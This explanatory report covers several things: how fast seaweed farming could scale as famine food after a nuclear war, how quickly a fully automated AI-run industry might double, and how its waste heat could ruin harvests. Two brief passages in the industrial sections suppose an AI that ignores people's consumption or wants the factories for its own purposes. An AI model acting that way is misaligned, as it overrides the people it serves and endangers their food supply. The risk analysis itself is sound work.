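In the best waters, seaweed could multiply fast enough to supply a large share of the world's calories within months, but people would have to build the farms and dryers. *Seaweed as a Resilient Food Solution After a Nuclear War* (Jehn, Dingal and colleagues, 2024) estimates that production could reach the equivalent of 45% of the world's food demand in around 9 to 14 months. People would eat only about a third of that, and the rest would replace animal feed and biofuel.

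### How fast seaweed can multiply

Seaweed farmers can grow their own planting material. In the tropics, they usually set aside part of each harvest, replant it and harvest again 45 to 60 days later, according to van Oort, Rukminasari and colleagues (2022), in *The Bio Economic Seaweed Model (BESeM) for modelling tropical seaweed cultivation*. If they replanted everything, the farmed area would grow exponentially:

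area after n cycles = starting area × (hectares that one harvested hectare can seed)ⁿ

Hinge, Grilo and colleagues (2025), in *Seaweed cultivation*, provide numbers for an example. Farmers put out 12 tonnes of wet seaweed per hectare and harvest it when it reaches 36 tonnes. At a steady 15% a day, that would take only 8 days. But crowded seaweed shades itself, so growth slows once the density passes 0.4 kg per square metre:

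growth rate = uncrowded rate × exp(−0.513 × (density − 0.4))

By harvest, the seaweed has reached a density of 3.6 kg per square metre and grows at about a fifth of its uncrowded rate. Hinge and colleagues therefore estimate that a crop takes 29 days to mature where uncrowded growth is 15% a day, and 96 days where it is 5%.

They also assume that storms, grazing animals and harvesting losses take 20% of the crop. That leaves about 29 tonnes from each hectare, enough to seed 2.4 new ones. Seaweed farms covered about 160,000 hectares in 2015. If all of them were ready to harvest on day 0 and farmers replanted everything every 29 days, the area would grow like this:

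| Day | Farmed area (hectares) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 160,000 |
| 29 | 380,000 |
| 58 | 920,000 |
| 87 | 2.2 million |
| 116 | 5.3 million |
| 145 | 12.7 million |
| 174 | 31 million |

Hinge and colleagues estimate that meeting 10% of the world's calorie needs would take over 15 million hectares. In this example, the seaweed could cover that area in about 5 months. It would take 8 to 10 months with the growing periods now usual in the tropics, and about 16 months at 5% daily growth. The starting stock matters much less than the growth rate, since starting with half as much seaweed would add only about three weeks.

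Nobody could build farms at the pace in the table. Between days 116 and 145, crews would have to set up about 256,000 hectares of new lines every day, more than existed worldwide in 2015. Once ropes or workers ran short, the farmed area would grow only as fast as crews could add lines. Even at a steady pace, reaching 15 million hectares in a year would require adding about 41,000 hectares a day.

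A shortage of rope would leave some seaweed to eat early on. While farms are expanding at full speed, eating seaweed leaves less to plant, but if there is no rope for it to grow on, people can eat it without slowing the expansion.

### The estimate for a nuclear winter

Jehn and colleagues simulated the growth of *Gracilaria tikvahiae*, an edible red seaweed, across the world's oceans. They ran an empirical model, based on observed growth, with ocean conditions from climate simulations of nuclear war. In the most severe case, 150 million tonnes of soot enter the stratosphere.

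The model's growth rate under ideal conditions is 30% a day, but few places come close. Hinge and colleagues, who use the same simulated growth rates, report that the best quarter of sites reach around 5 to 15% a day. The example above therefore describes very good sites. Slower zones can produce the same amount of food, but they need a much larger farm area.

In simulations, seaweed still grows in the tropics after even the most severe war. It grows better after more severe wars because stronger vertical mixing brings more nutrients to the surface. These results assume that the ocean can still support seaweed, which might not be true if industry overheated the planet.

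Supplying 45% of minimum calorie needs would take about 1.3 billion tonnes of dry seaweed a year, assuming 2,232 kcal per kilogram, as Hinge and colleagues do. In zones with 15% daily growth, a hectare yields about 33 dry tonnes a year, so the farms would cover about 39 million hectares. That is 0.1% of the ocean's area but more than 240 times the area farmed in 2015.

By the arithmetic above, the seaweed itself could spread that far in about 6 months. Jehn and colleagues estimate 9 to 14 months because the speed of building farms is the main limit in their model.

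Rope is one likely shortage. García Martínez and colleagues point out that rope makers would have to expand along with the farms, and recommend planning ahead for the machines that make fibre and twist rope. ALLFED has also looked for substitutes. Its paper *Open source flexible material tensile testing apparatus* reports that the strongest strip of denim tested, about 20 cm wide, withstood a pull of up to 1.65 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 170 kg. This does not show that scrap cloth would survive months of waves and salt water.

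The study's 2023 preprint gave a higher estimate, with production reaching 70% of calorie demand in 7 to 16 months. The published version has both a lower target and slower expansion, with an implied average gain of 3 to 5 percentage points a month, down from 4 to 10 in the preprint.

Neither abstract explains the change. The published one adds that the main limit is how quickly farms can be built, so the team may have adopted more cautious assumptions about construction. ALLFED's estimates for sugar and gas protein also fell with further work.

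### The share that people would eat

The 45% figure measures the total energy in the seaweed, regardless of use. ALLFED's *Growing Seaweed to Feed the World During Disasters* breaks this down into 15% for food, 10% for feed and 50% for biofuels. These add up to 75%, not 45%, so they must be shares of three different totals. On this reading, seaweed would meet 15% of human food needs, 10% of animal feed demand and 50% of biofuel demand.

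The 15% figure is the right one for judging whether people would run out of food. Replacing feed and biofuel with seaweed helps only if it frees grain for people, and the estimate of 5.6 months of world reserves already assumes that people eat all the grain. Adding the full 45% would count some of that benefit twice. Animals fed on seaweed would produce some meat and milk, but with far fewer calories than they ate. Seaweed fuel could still be useful for boats and trucks.

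Even 15% may be too much. Hinge and colleagues say the iodine and fibre in seaweed would make it difficult for people to get much more than 10% of their calories from it without extra processing. For an adult eating 2,100 kcal a day, 10% is about 94 grams of dry seaweed, or 860 grams fresh. That would also supply 9 to 18 grams of protein, which would be useful in a diet high in sugar.

Too much iodine can disrupt the thyroid. Boiling seaweed removes much of its iodine but can also remove nutrients. Differences in digestion are harder to address. East Asians generally have gut bacteria that break down seaweed better, so the same meal might give other people fewer calories.

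Hinge and colleagues expect people who rarely eat seaweed now to adopt it more slowly, including in parts of Africa. Yet Nigeria and Angola are among the countries where seaweed would be cheapest to produce. Probiotics might help with digestion, and factories can separate the protein from the fibre, but there has been little reason to develop such methods while other food is cheaper.

### Drying and cost

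Fresh *Gracilaria* is about 89% water. People near the coast could eat it fresh, but seaweed for storage or long-distance transport needs to be dried. Producing a kilogram of dry seaweed requires removing about 8 kg of water, which takes around 10 kWh in an industrial dryer, nearly four times the food energy in the dried seaweed.

Farmers today often dry seaweed in the open air, but Hinge and colleagues find that the air in a severe nuclear winter would be too damp for this at most high-yielding sites. Drying enough seaweed to supply 10% of the world's calories would then take about 350 million tonnes of coal a year, or 4% of world production. Wood kilns are simpler to build but would roughly double the cost of drying.

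The assumption that seaweed must be dried by machine might be too pessimistic for an industrial disaster. If sunlight were normal and the air dry enough, farmers could dry it in the open air and avoid most of the fuel and machinery. An earlier study put the cost of drying on Indonesian farms at about $51 a tonne, compared with the $230 that Hinge and colleagues expect in a nuclear winter. However, air drying takes 64 hours of work per tonne instead of 1.6, and a hotter climate could be more humid.

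Growing and drying seaweed in the cheapest areas would cost about $400 to $450 per dry tonne, which is affordable in a famine. The world could produce up to 250 million tonnes a year for $500 a tonne or less. That would supply about 9% of calorie needs, or 8% if people wasted 12% of it. The world could produce around 750 million tonnes a year at up to $1,000 a tonne.

The 1.3 billion tonnes needed to reach 45% is well beyond that. Hinge and colleagues count only sites within 46 km of a port and in water at most 100 metres deep. Some of the best growth in the simulation is in the Pacific, far from land. Reaching 45% would therefore require more expensive coastal sites or farms far out at sea.

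The cost study is not an independent check on speed. It takes its growth rates from Jehn and colleagues, shares several authors with them and simply assumes a year of construction followed by six years of production. But it does show what the farms would need:

| | Farms worked by hand | Mechanised farms |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment per hectare | $4,005 | $124,261 |
| Work per hectare each year | 2,477 hours | 65 hours |
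| Equipment for 15 million hectares | $60 billion | $1.9 trillion |
| Full-time workers for 15 million hectares | 16 million | 430,000 |

These figures leave out drying. The lower rows multiply the costs and hours by 15 million hectares and assume a 44-hour week.

The cheapest producers in the study all farm by hand. Their equipment would cost about an eighth of the $489 billion yearly budget that ALLFED assumes for factory foods. They would need ropes and small boats, so they wouldn't compete with factories for centrifuges or pressurised tanks. The difficulty would be recruiting 16 million workers. Over 6 million people now farm seaweed, and many of them grow other species. García Martínez and colleagues think inexperienced crews could install simple lines fairly quickly, so training should be less of an obstacle than for welders or process engineers.

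Mechanised farms would avoid the labour shortage but need far more equipment. If people still controlled a highly automated industry, this equipment might become much cheaper and faster to build. Hinge and colleagues don't consider that case.

Most of the productive sites lie within 25 degrees of the equator. Indonesia, Nigeria and India account for 37% of the seaweed that the world could produce for $1,000 a tonne or less. Other countries would have to import it, and many producers would need foreign equipment and money. The investment comes to about 10% of a year's GDP in Indonesia, 33% in Cameroon and 166% in Madagascar. If trade broke down, simple farms could still feed coastal areas, but seaweed would do little for people inland or in colder countries.

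### From today's farms to a famine supply

World seaweed production is large by wet weight but supplies few calories. FAO counted 35.8 million tonnes of algae in 2019, 97% of it farmed, and its 2026 seaweed analysis gives a total of 37.8 million tonnes for 2022. Down To Earth reports that output was about 40 million tonnes by 2024. If all of this has the same water content as *Gracilaria*, it comes to 4.4 million dry tonnes, enough to meet about 0.15% of the world's calorie needs.

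Seaweed output has grown by about 2% a year since 2019. García Martínez and colleagues cite a World Bank scenario in which output grows by 14% a year and reaches 500 million dry tonnes by 2050. A famine programme would need half that amount within about a year.

*Gracilaria* production has grown much faster than the seaweed industry as a whole. Farmers produced 56,000 tonnes in 2000 and 3.45 million in 2018, according to *Floating raft culture of Gracilariopsis longissima for optimum biomass yield performance*. Figures for 2022 in the United Nations' *Small-scale aquaculture* add up to about 7.6 million tonnes. That is about a 135-fold increase in 22 years, more than the 90-fold expansion in farmed area that Hinge and colleagues say the world would need to get 10% of its calories from seaweed. This growth shows that this kind of farming can expand greatly, but the farmers were producing for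 ordinary buyers, so it is weak evidence of how fast they could expand if governments bought everything they grew.

Indonesia is the most important test because it has the largest potential output in the cost study. Its farmers harvested 11.6 million wet tonnes of seaweed in 2025, 18% more than the year before (Antara News, *Indonesia turns to seaweed as strategic solution for food security*, 2026). At that rate, output would double about every four years. Hinge and colleagues think the country could produce 116 million dry tonnes after a nuclear winter, about 90 times the 2025 harvest by dry weight.

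Indonesia's fisheries minister says the industry already has problems with seedling quality, unstable prices and logistics. Farmers grow only six of the country's 1,006 native species, mainly those used to make carrageenan, a food thickener. Switching to edible, faster-growing species shouldn't require very different equipment, but farmers would first need enough healthy planting material.

About 97% of the world's algae comes from Asia, but Hinge and colleagues expect much lower yields in China and other parts of East Asia during a nuclear winter. Growers would therefore have to send cuttings or spores to new farms in the tropics, including some in Africa and South America. García Martínez and colleagues recommend planning these shipments before a disaster and running pilot tests of rapid farm construction.

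Shipments of cuttings could spread disease. *A new Progressive Management Pathway for improving seaweed biosecurity* partly attributes the recent rise in infections and pests to the industry's rapid expansion and globalisation. A famine programme would expand far faster, leaving less time to inspect each batch. If an infection reached the farms supplying cuttings, growers could lose the planting material for the next farms as well as the harvest.

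## How fast automated industry might grow

Seaweed farms can expand quickly because each harvest provides planting material for a larger one. Industry could grow in much the same way if machines could do all the physical work of making more machines. At present, a country that doubles its factories needs far more workers, which it can't manufacture. If robots did the work, factories could make them too, and output could grow as fast as the whole system of mines, power plants and workshops could copy itself. Researchers call this an industrial explosion.

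Estimates of automated industry's doubling time, the time it takes output to double, range from days to several years, largely because they describe different stages of growth. The date when AI becomes able to run industry would affect when this growth starts but would have little effect on its speed.

### AI directing human workers

In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect that AI will first direct human workers, then robots will replace those workers, and finally very small machines will build things much faster than any factory can today.

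In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI could watch and advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that bringing average workers closer to the best ones would double output, running every firm as well as the top firms would triple it, and moving office workers into manual jobs would double it again. They multiply these gains to get 12, which they round to "about 10X". They say in the summary of *The Industrial Explosion* that this could happen within a few years.

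A tenfold rise is probably too high an estimate. In the third part of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates a much smaller gain from better management. He cites US data showing that a plant near the top of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than an average plant, and he assumes that AI could close only about a third of such gaps. Davidson and Hadshar also don't account for the limits of existing machines. Binder's figures imply that running every US plant every hour of the week would only about double the output of existing equipment, so most of a tenfold rise couldn't happen until new factories were built.

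### Robots making robots

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the starting doubling time in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it.

One way to estimate how fast automated industry might grow is to compare what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The post gives these figures in billions, which must be a mistake.) If all that value went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar guess that very capable AI managers would cut this by a factor of two to four, to roughly a year or less.

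The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and gets twice as much done per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would repay its cost in 5 months. But a fast-growing robot population would need new factories, which take a year or two to build, so the estimate rises to 1–2 years. It is then halved because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's price.

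Both calculations give a doubling time of about a year, but only after adjustments that are mostly guesses. The post's main text also gives about a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years". Davidson and Hadshar point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years. But those industries could draw steel, power and workers from a much larger economy, which would be impossible if the whole economy were doubling.

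Growth could then speed up, because products get cheaper as factories gain experience. Based on other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Starting from a one-year doubling time, that implies:

| Doublings needed to double the growth rate | Time until robots double in under a week | Growth in robots by then |
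|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 64-fold |
| 3 | 6 years | 260,000-fold |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 billion-fold |

In the middle case, weekly doubling would begin only after the number of robots had grown about 260,000-fold. Any harm to harvests would probably have come long before then. Weekly doubling could matter earlier only if costs fell unusually fast, or if AI invented much better machines before industry had grown much.

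Davidson and Hadshar base their upper limit on growth speed on animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think machine populations might eventually double in days or weeks. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Denain and Ho accept that flies prove fast doubling is physically possible but call the analogy weak evidence about AI. Flies also have an easier task, since they eat sugar and protein made by other organisms, whereas a self-copying industry has to start with ore.

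### What industries buy from each other

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work and companies reinvested everything they made. The calculation uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry now buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. It also uses companion tables that record the buildings and equipment each industry needs.

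A made-up economy with two industries shows the method. One industry makes machines, including factories and robots, and the other makes materials and energy.

- Making $100 of machines uses up $50 of materials.
- Making $100 of materials also uses up $50 of materials, such as the coal burned to smelt steel.
- To make $100 of output a year, the machine industry needs $50 of machines in place and the materials industry needs $75.
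- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose the economy makes $100 of each product a year. The two industries use up all the materials, and they have $125 of machines in place. Of the $100 of new machines, $12.50 replace worn-out ones and $87.50 add to the stock. The stock therefore grows at 87.50 ÷ 125, or 70% a year. If growth is continuous:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ growth rate = 0.693 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 1 year

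If people consumed half of the added output, the growth rate would fall to 35% and doubling would take two years. If they consumed all of it, the economy wouldn't grow. Today's economy is close to that point. Binder notes that people consume about four-fifths of output, and that most investment only replaces what has worn out.

With real data, the calculation covers 398 industries, plus one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. A computer finds the mix in which all of them can grow at the same rate, as fast as possible, while this holds for every product:

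output = inputs used up + replacements + growth rate × equipment in place

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder adds complications one at a time. Converted from growth rates to months, the doubling times are:

| What the estimate includes | Plants run 24/7 with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
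| Costlier mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the two columns. Tables for 16 rich countries give similar results, with an average of 1.3 years before labour costs. Germany is slowest, at 1.8 years. Binder found no reliable data for China but expects it to be somewhat faster.

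The result depends more on the price of robots than Binder's article suggests. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would make no significant difference. In the series, the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18 when robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected. That is still far faster than any economy has grown, so the main conclusion holds.

### The slow first doubling

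All these figures are for an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries, and no economy does. In that mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% in the US now, and construction about 20%, compared with 5%. Much of what the US produces is of little use for building factories.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift from today's US economy and uses energy output to measure progress, because everything needs energy and its supply is slow to expand. In the model, machinery and metals double within months, while energy takes 4 to 5 years under the most plausible combinations of construction delays and reinvestment. With half of output reinvested and an average delay of six months, energy doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later.

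Investing more at the start wouldn't speed up growth much. In a simpler version of the model, investors divert part of the economy's output to a separate robot-run sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they divert 13%, but it still doubles in about twelve if they divert only 0.1%, because the sector's own growth soon matters more than the initial investment.

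These models assume that full automation arrives all at once and that people never consume less than they do now. Gradual automation before then would make the first doubling quicker, because some robots and factories would already exist. An AI that didn't care about people could also ignore their consumption. Binder doesn't model this case.

### Ore, fuel and building time

Binder finds that even large increases in the cost of mining would slow growth very little, because mining is only about 1% of output. Copper is one of the harder cases. Miners now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper. In an economy five times as large, the ore would be about 0.25% copper, and miners would need twice as much equipment per tonne of copper. In an economy ten times as large, the ore would be close to the grade at which copper no longer forms separate mineral grains, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000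 times as much energy. But aluminium is abundant and can replace copper in most wiring.

Energy is a stronger constraint. Binder estimates that building an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning that much of it would severely warm the planet. Switching entirely to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 18, and switching to nuclear power would lengthen it to about 17. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed, so the doubling time with today's solar technology would probably be longer than 18 months.

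Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, about the fastest builders now manage, and most factories take one to two years. Binder thinks robot crews could cut that to three to six months. Complicated plants can take much longer. The emergency schedule for a gas protein plant is 22 to 29 months. If all buildings took two years to build, the economy would still double in about 14 months, because each part would wait only a year on average before coming into use.

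At higher speeds, delays would set the pace. In the third part of the series, Binder gives a formula for a simple economy with one industry:

growth rate = yearly output per unit of capital × e^(−growth rate × delay)

Suppose each machine makes two machines a year. If new machines start producing immediately, their number doubles in about 4 months. If they take six months to start, it doubles in about 7. If each machine made 20 a year instead, doubling would take under two weeks with no delay but about 10 weeks with the six-month delay. Weekly doubling would therefore require new factories to open within weeks, whatever their design.

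Binder deliberately leaves out the years that customers now wait for gas turbines and transformers, because they spend most of that time in a queue, not waiting for manufacture. That makes sense for the long-run growth rate, but in the first few years companies would still have to wait for manufacturers to build more turbine and transformer factories.

Binder also assumes that permits take no time. Removing permits from the gas protein schedule shortened it by less than a month, but permits would matter far more if governments refused to grant them.

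### How fast better methods could go

Binder's one-year estimate assumes that robots would use methods designed around people. In part three, Binder looks for faster ways to produce the same goods without new inventions. Companies could do without offices and build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since a machine that lasts 30 years has little advantage in an economy that doubles every year. They could also return to older methods. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers than a modern one but less equipment, and equipment is what limits growth once labour is cheap. Together, these changes give a doubling time of 4 to 8 months.

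In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how fast energy supply could grow with better technology. A power system can't double faster than it generates the energy needed to build a copy of itself, and today's solar panels take about a year to do that. Most of their material is there to make them last for decades. Binder's design replaces them with thin plastic film that lasts a year, which robots unroll and staple to the ground. Including storage and 1,000 km of power lines, this system would generate the energy needed to build it in about 10 days. Allowing for the factories that make it and for construction time, it could double in 16 days. Across several designs, with generous allowances for transport delays, the doubling time ranges from about 10 days to a month.

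This is better evidence for very fast growth than the comparison with fruit flies, because other researchers can check each component. Denain and Ho call it the only public example they know of someone working out in detail what advanced AI could build. But it covers only energy and depends on a kind of solar cell that no one yet makes at scale. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run short after a few doublings of world power supply, though other designs might avoid caesium and the sea contains plenty of iodine. Binder admits that robots, vehicles and chips could take longer to double than power supplies, because they need much longer supply chains.

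An engineer commenting on part three estimated a similar speed using a different argument. Most industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale, though ovens and electric motors are among the exceptions. A machine shop at one-fifth scale could therefore copy itself in about five weeks, compared with a year at full size.

### Would it actually happen?

Some economists doubt that an economy can ever be fully automated. In the model of Jones and Tonetti, every task is essential, so the tasks machines can't do are "weak links" that keep total production finite even if output of everything else is unlimited. Binder replies that people freed from other jobs could do the missing tasks. If machines could do 19 tasks in 20, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short. That is a little over four doublings, and Binder expects AI to have mastered the remaining tasks by then. The reply works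 if people can learn the missing tasks quickly. If it does, weak links might not stop growth until industry was already enormous.

Chip production might also limit growth. A commenter on the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that chipmaking is so complex and slow to expand that more spending might not speed it up enough. Binder answered that chips account for only a small share of the equipment a growing economy needs, but conceded that a bottleneck inside a broader industry might not show up in the tables.

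Another commenter asked who would buy all the goods if people already have the cars they want. Someone replied that factories can keep supplying each other without consumers, and that rival armies could use almost unlimited amounts of equipment. If people stayed in charge and mainly wanted to live well, weak demand could slow growth considerably. But Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. If an AI wanted the factories for its own purposes, consumer demand wouldn't matter.

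Regulation could slow growth much more than shortages of copper or workers. Binder expects regulation to delay growth but not stop it, because any country that allowed robot factories would soon be far richer and better armed than those that banned them. This is a political argument, and the input-output tables provide no evidence for it. Binder's model also assumes a country can build a complete industrial economy by itself, but today only a few companies make the most advanced chips and the tools for producing them. If the governments that control those companies cooperated, they could probably hold other countries back for years.

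The most general objection is in Grilo's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026). Grilo accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion is possible, but thinks the analyses "say very little about its likelihood". Grilo puts the risk of human extinction in the next ten years at roughly one in 10 million. Binder partly concedes the point about likelihood. In the first part of the series, he writes that economists who expect slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. The one-year figure is therefore best read as conditional. If machines can do all the work and their owners reinvest most of the output, there is no obvious physical reason why industry couldn't double about once a year.

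### Robots in 2026

Factories are still a long way from that condition. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* reports that the number of industrial robots in use rose by 9% in 2025, to 5 million. At that rate, the number would double in about eight years. Davidson and Hadshar say the previous doubling took six years, so growth seems to have slowed slightly.

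China is expanding faster. The federation counted 354,000 robots installed there in 2025, 20% more than the year before and 59% of the world total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). But the federation expects the Chinese market to grow by only 5 to 10% a year through 2029.

These figures mostly cover machines such as robot arms, many of which repeat a programmed movement, so they could miss the early growth of more flexible robots. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* covers more types and finds that production doubles about every three years on average. Production of humanoid robots could grow much faster at first, because makers of most parts have spare capacity. The main exception is precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move accurately, which limit output to about 500,000 humanoids a year. That is around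 30 times what the industry was producing, but much higher output would require new factories.

In Binder's model, more than 20 million robots are in use four years after full automation. At 500,000 robots a year, reaching that number would take 40 years, so the model depends on manufacturers building many more gear factories early on. Epoch AI expects the limit to rise as suppliers respond to demand, and gear production is much easier to expand than production of advanced chips.

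The doubling times below are better read as possible stages of growth than as competing forecasts. The best-supported estimate is that the first doubling after full automation would take several years and later ones about a year each. Doubling in under four months would need technology that no one has yet used at scale.

| Doubling time | Who defends it | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| One week | Davidson and Hadshar, who give days or weeks as the eventual limit | Tiny machines that copy themselves as fast as insects; probably only after many earlier doublings |
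| One month | Binder, for energy supply alone; the engineer who proposed miniature factories, at about five weeks | Short-lived solar film or very small machines, new factories within weeks, and no slower industry holding back the rest |
| Three months | Nobody as a separate forecast; Davidson and Hadshar's middle learning rate would reach it after about 4.5 years and 64-fold growth | Robots keep getting cheaper to make; Binder's fastest estimate without new technology is four months |
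| One year | Davidson and Hadshar, as a starting speed; Binder, as a sustained one | Full automation, today's production methods, the right mix of industries and nearly all output reinvested |
| Several years | Binder, for the first doubling of energy output; Epoch AI, for recent growth in robot production | For Binder, full automation starting from today's economy; for Epoch AI, no automation beyond what companies already have |

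## How industrial growth could reduce harvests, and with how much warning

An automated industry whose energy use kept doubling would eventually harm farming, but how large it could grow first would depend on its energy source. If it ran on solar farms, after three to five doublings it could need as much land as the world's crops now occupy. If it ran on nuclear power, it could grow for about nine doublings before its waste heat ruined most harvests. Even without growing, it could take fertiliser and fuel away from farms.

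The physical constants and the effects of warming on crops come from published work. The numbers of doublings and the warning times come from simple arithmetic on those figures, not from a climate model. The totals for cropland, solar farms and water are round numbers.

### Waste heat

Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, as the physics blog Do the Math explains. World energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is a steady 19 terawatts, or 19 trillion watts. Averaged over the Earth's surface, it comes to:

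19 × 10¹² W ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m² ≈ 0.037 watts per square metre

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air has a much larger effect, trapping an extra 3.93 watts per square metre, give or take 0.47, according to Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues in *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity*, a chapter of the 2021 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. For the heat released by energy use to match that, energy use would have to grow about 105-fold, or 6.7 doublings. This would take more than 270 years at 2025's growth rate of 1.7%, but less than seven years at one doubling a year.

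Forster and colleagues' best estimate is that doubled carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. If a watt of waste heat has the same effect as a watt trapped by carbon dioxide, energy from fuel or reactors would cause this much warming:

| Energy use compared with today | Doublings | Waste heat (W/m²) | Eventual extra warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 °C |
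| 32 times | 5 | 1.2 | 0.9 °C |
| 64 times | 6 | 2.4 | 1.8 °C |
| 128 times | 7 | 4.8 | 3.6 °C |
| 256 times | 8 | 9.5 | 7 °C |
| 512 times | 9 | 19 | 15 °C |

The first five doublings would have little effect on the climate, but the next four would transform it. The estimates in the last two rows are the least reliable and are probably too low, because Forster and colleagues expect each extra watt to cause more warming as the planet gets hotter.

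Other studies of waste heat cover much longer periods. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) uses simple models to study whether Earth-like planets stay habitable while a technological species keeps increasing its energy use. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, set the limit at an Earth surface temperature of 100 °C. Their formula implies that energy use would have to double 13 or 14 times from today to reach that limit, depending on the starting temperature. If all energy use grew at the 15% a year that they report for AI's electricity demand, this would take more than 60 years. But their model leaves out agriculture, and crops would die four or five doublings before the surface reached 100 °C.

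Solar power would cause less warming, because sunlight heats the ground even without panels. A panel adds heat only if it is darker than what it covers. Suppose a panel turns 20% of the sunlight into electricity and absorbs 10 percentage points more of it than the ground did. Each unit of electricity then adds half a unit of heat, compared with about three for a nuclear plant. If enough land were available, a solar-powered industry could therefore grow about six times larger than a nuclear-powered one for the same warming.

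### What warming does to crops

*Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation* (Hultgren and Nath, 2025) is the most thorough study, covering six staple crops in 12,658 regions. It estimates that each degree of warming reduces global food production by 550 trillion kcal a year, even after farmers adapt. That is 120 kcal per person per day, or about 5% of the energy in the world's cereal harvest. *Climate change cuts global crop yields, even when farmers adapt*, from the Stanford Doerr School of Sustainability, notes that some earlier studies had suggested warming could raise food production.

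Estimates for single crops vary widely. *A global dataset for the projected impacts of climate change* gives median yield losses per degree of warming, without adaptation, of 7.1% for maize, 4.0% for soybeans, 3.7% for wheat and 2.3% for rice. But at least a quarter of the estimates for soybeans, wheat and rice show gains.

On Hultgren and Nath's figures, 3 °C of extra warming would cause a loss equivalent to about 16% of the cereal harvest. The 30% loss that the world could bear without drawing on its reserves would require nearly 6 °C of extra warming, or between seven and eight doublings of energy use.

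Importing countries would be in trouble much earlier. *Plant responses to climate change* cites a projection that 2 °C of warming would cut production in the four biggest maize exporters by 53 million tonnes. That is a small part of the world's maize, but it equals 43% of global maize exports. Today's breadbaskets would be among the regions with the greatest losses, according to Climate Impact Lab's *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, a summary of Hultgren and Nath's research.

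A near-total loss is far outside the range of these estimates. Extrapolating them linearly would put it at about 19 °C of warming, but plants don't decline linearly as temperature rises. *Plant responses to climate change* reports that wheat fails completely at a mean daily temperature of 35 °C, and that a few days above 24 °C at the start of flowering already do substantial damage. A field that now averages 20 °C in the growing season would reach 35 °C after 15 °C of warming, or about nine doublings.

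So 15 °C is a reasonable but rough guess for the ruinous level. Wheat in hot countries would fail with less warming, while farmers in Canada or Siberia might still harvest a crop at that level. Waste heat could be somewhat worse for crops than the same warming from carbon dioxide, because carbon dioxide helps many plants grow.

### The delay before the planet warms

Temperature lags behind heating because the oceans take up most of the heat, 91% of it in recent decades. When carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, it doubles after about 70 years. Forster and colleagues expect 1.8 °C of warming by then and 3 °C eventually. An industrial explosion would heat the planet much faster, so temperature would lag further behind.

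A simple model that treats the top 70 metres of the ocean as one well-mixed layer gives a rough idea of how much larger:

warming ≈ heating ÷ (1.3 + 6.4 × growth rate)

Heating is in watts per square metre. The growth rate is continuous, so doubling every year is a rate of 0.69 a year. The 1.3 is the extra heat the planet radiates for each degree it warms, and the 6.4 is the heating that would warm the ocean layer by one degree in a year.

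If industry doubled every year, the planet would have warmed by only 0.7 °C when waste heat matched the effect of doubled carbon dioxide. Warming would reach 3 °C about two years later, when industry was more than four times larger. If industry doubled every month, that delay would be about five months, and industry would grow about 40-fold during it. Crops would probably suffer sooner, because land warms faster than the sea.

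The lag makes it riskier to wait for damage before stopping. If industry doubled yearly until the planet had warmed by 1.5 °C and then stopped growing, the existing factories would go on to warm it by more than 6 °C. Shutting down the factories would stop the waste heat at once, and the ocean would slowly cool, but carbon dioxide would stay in the air long afterward.

### Greenhouse gases and smoke

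Fossil fuels supplied 86% of the world's energy in 2025, and total emissions were 41 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to the Energy Institute. If automated industry kept the same mix of fuels, its emissions would grow as it expanded.

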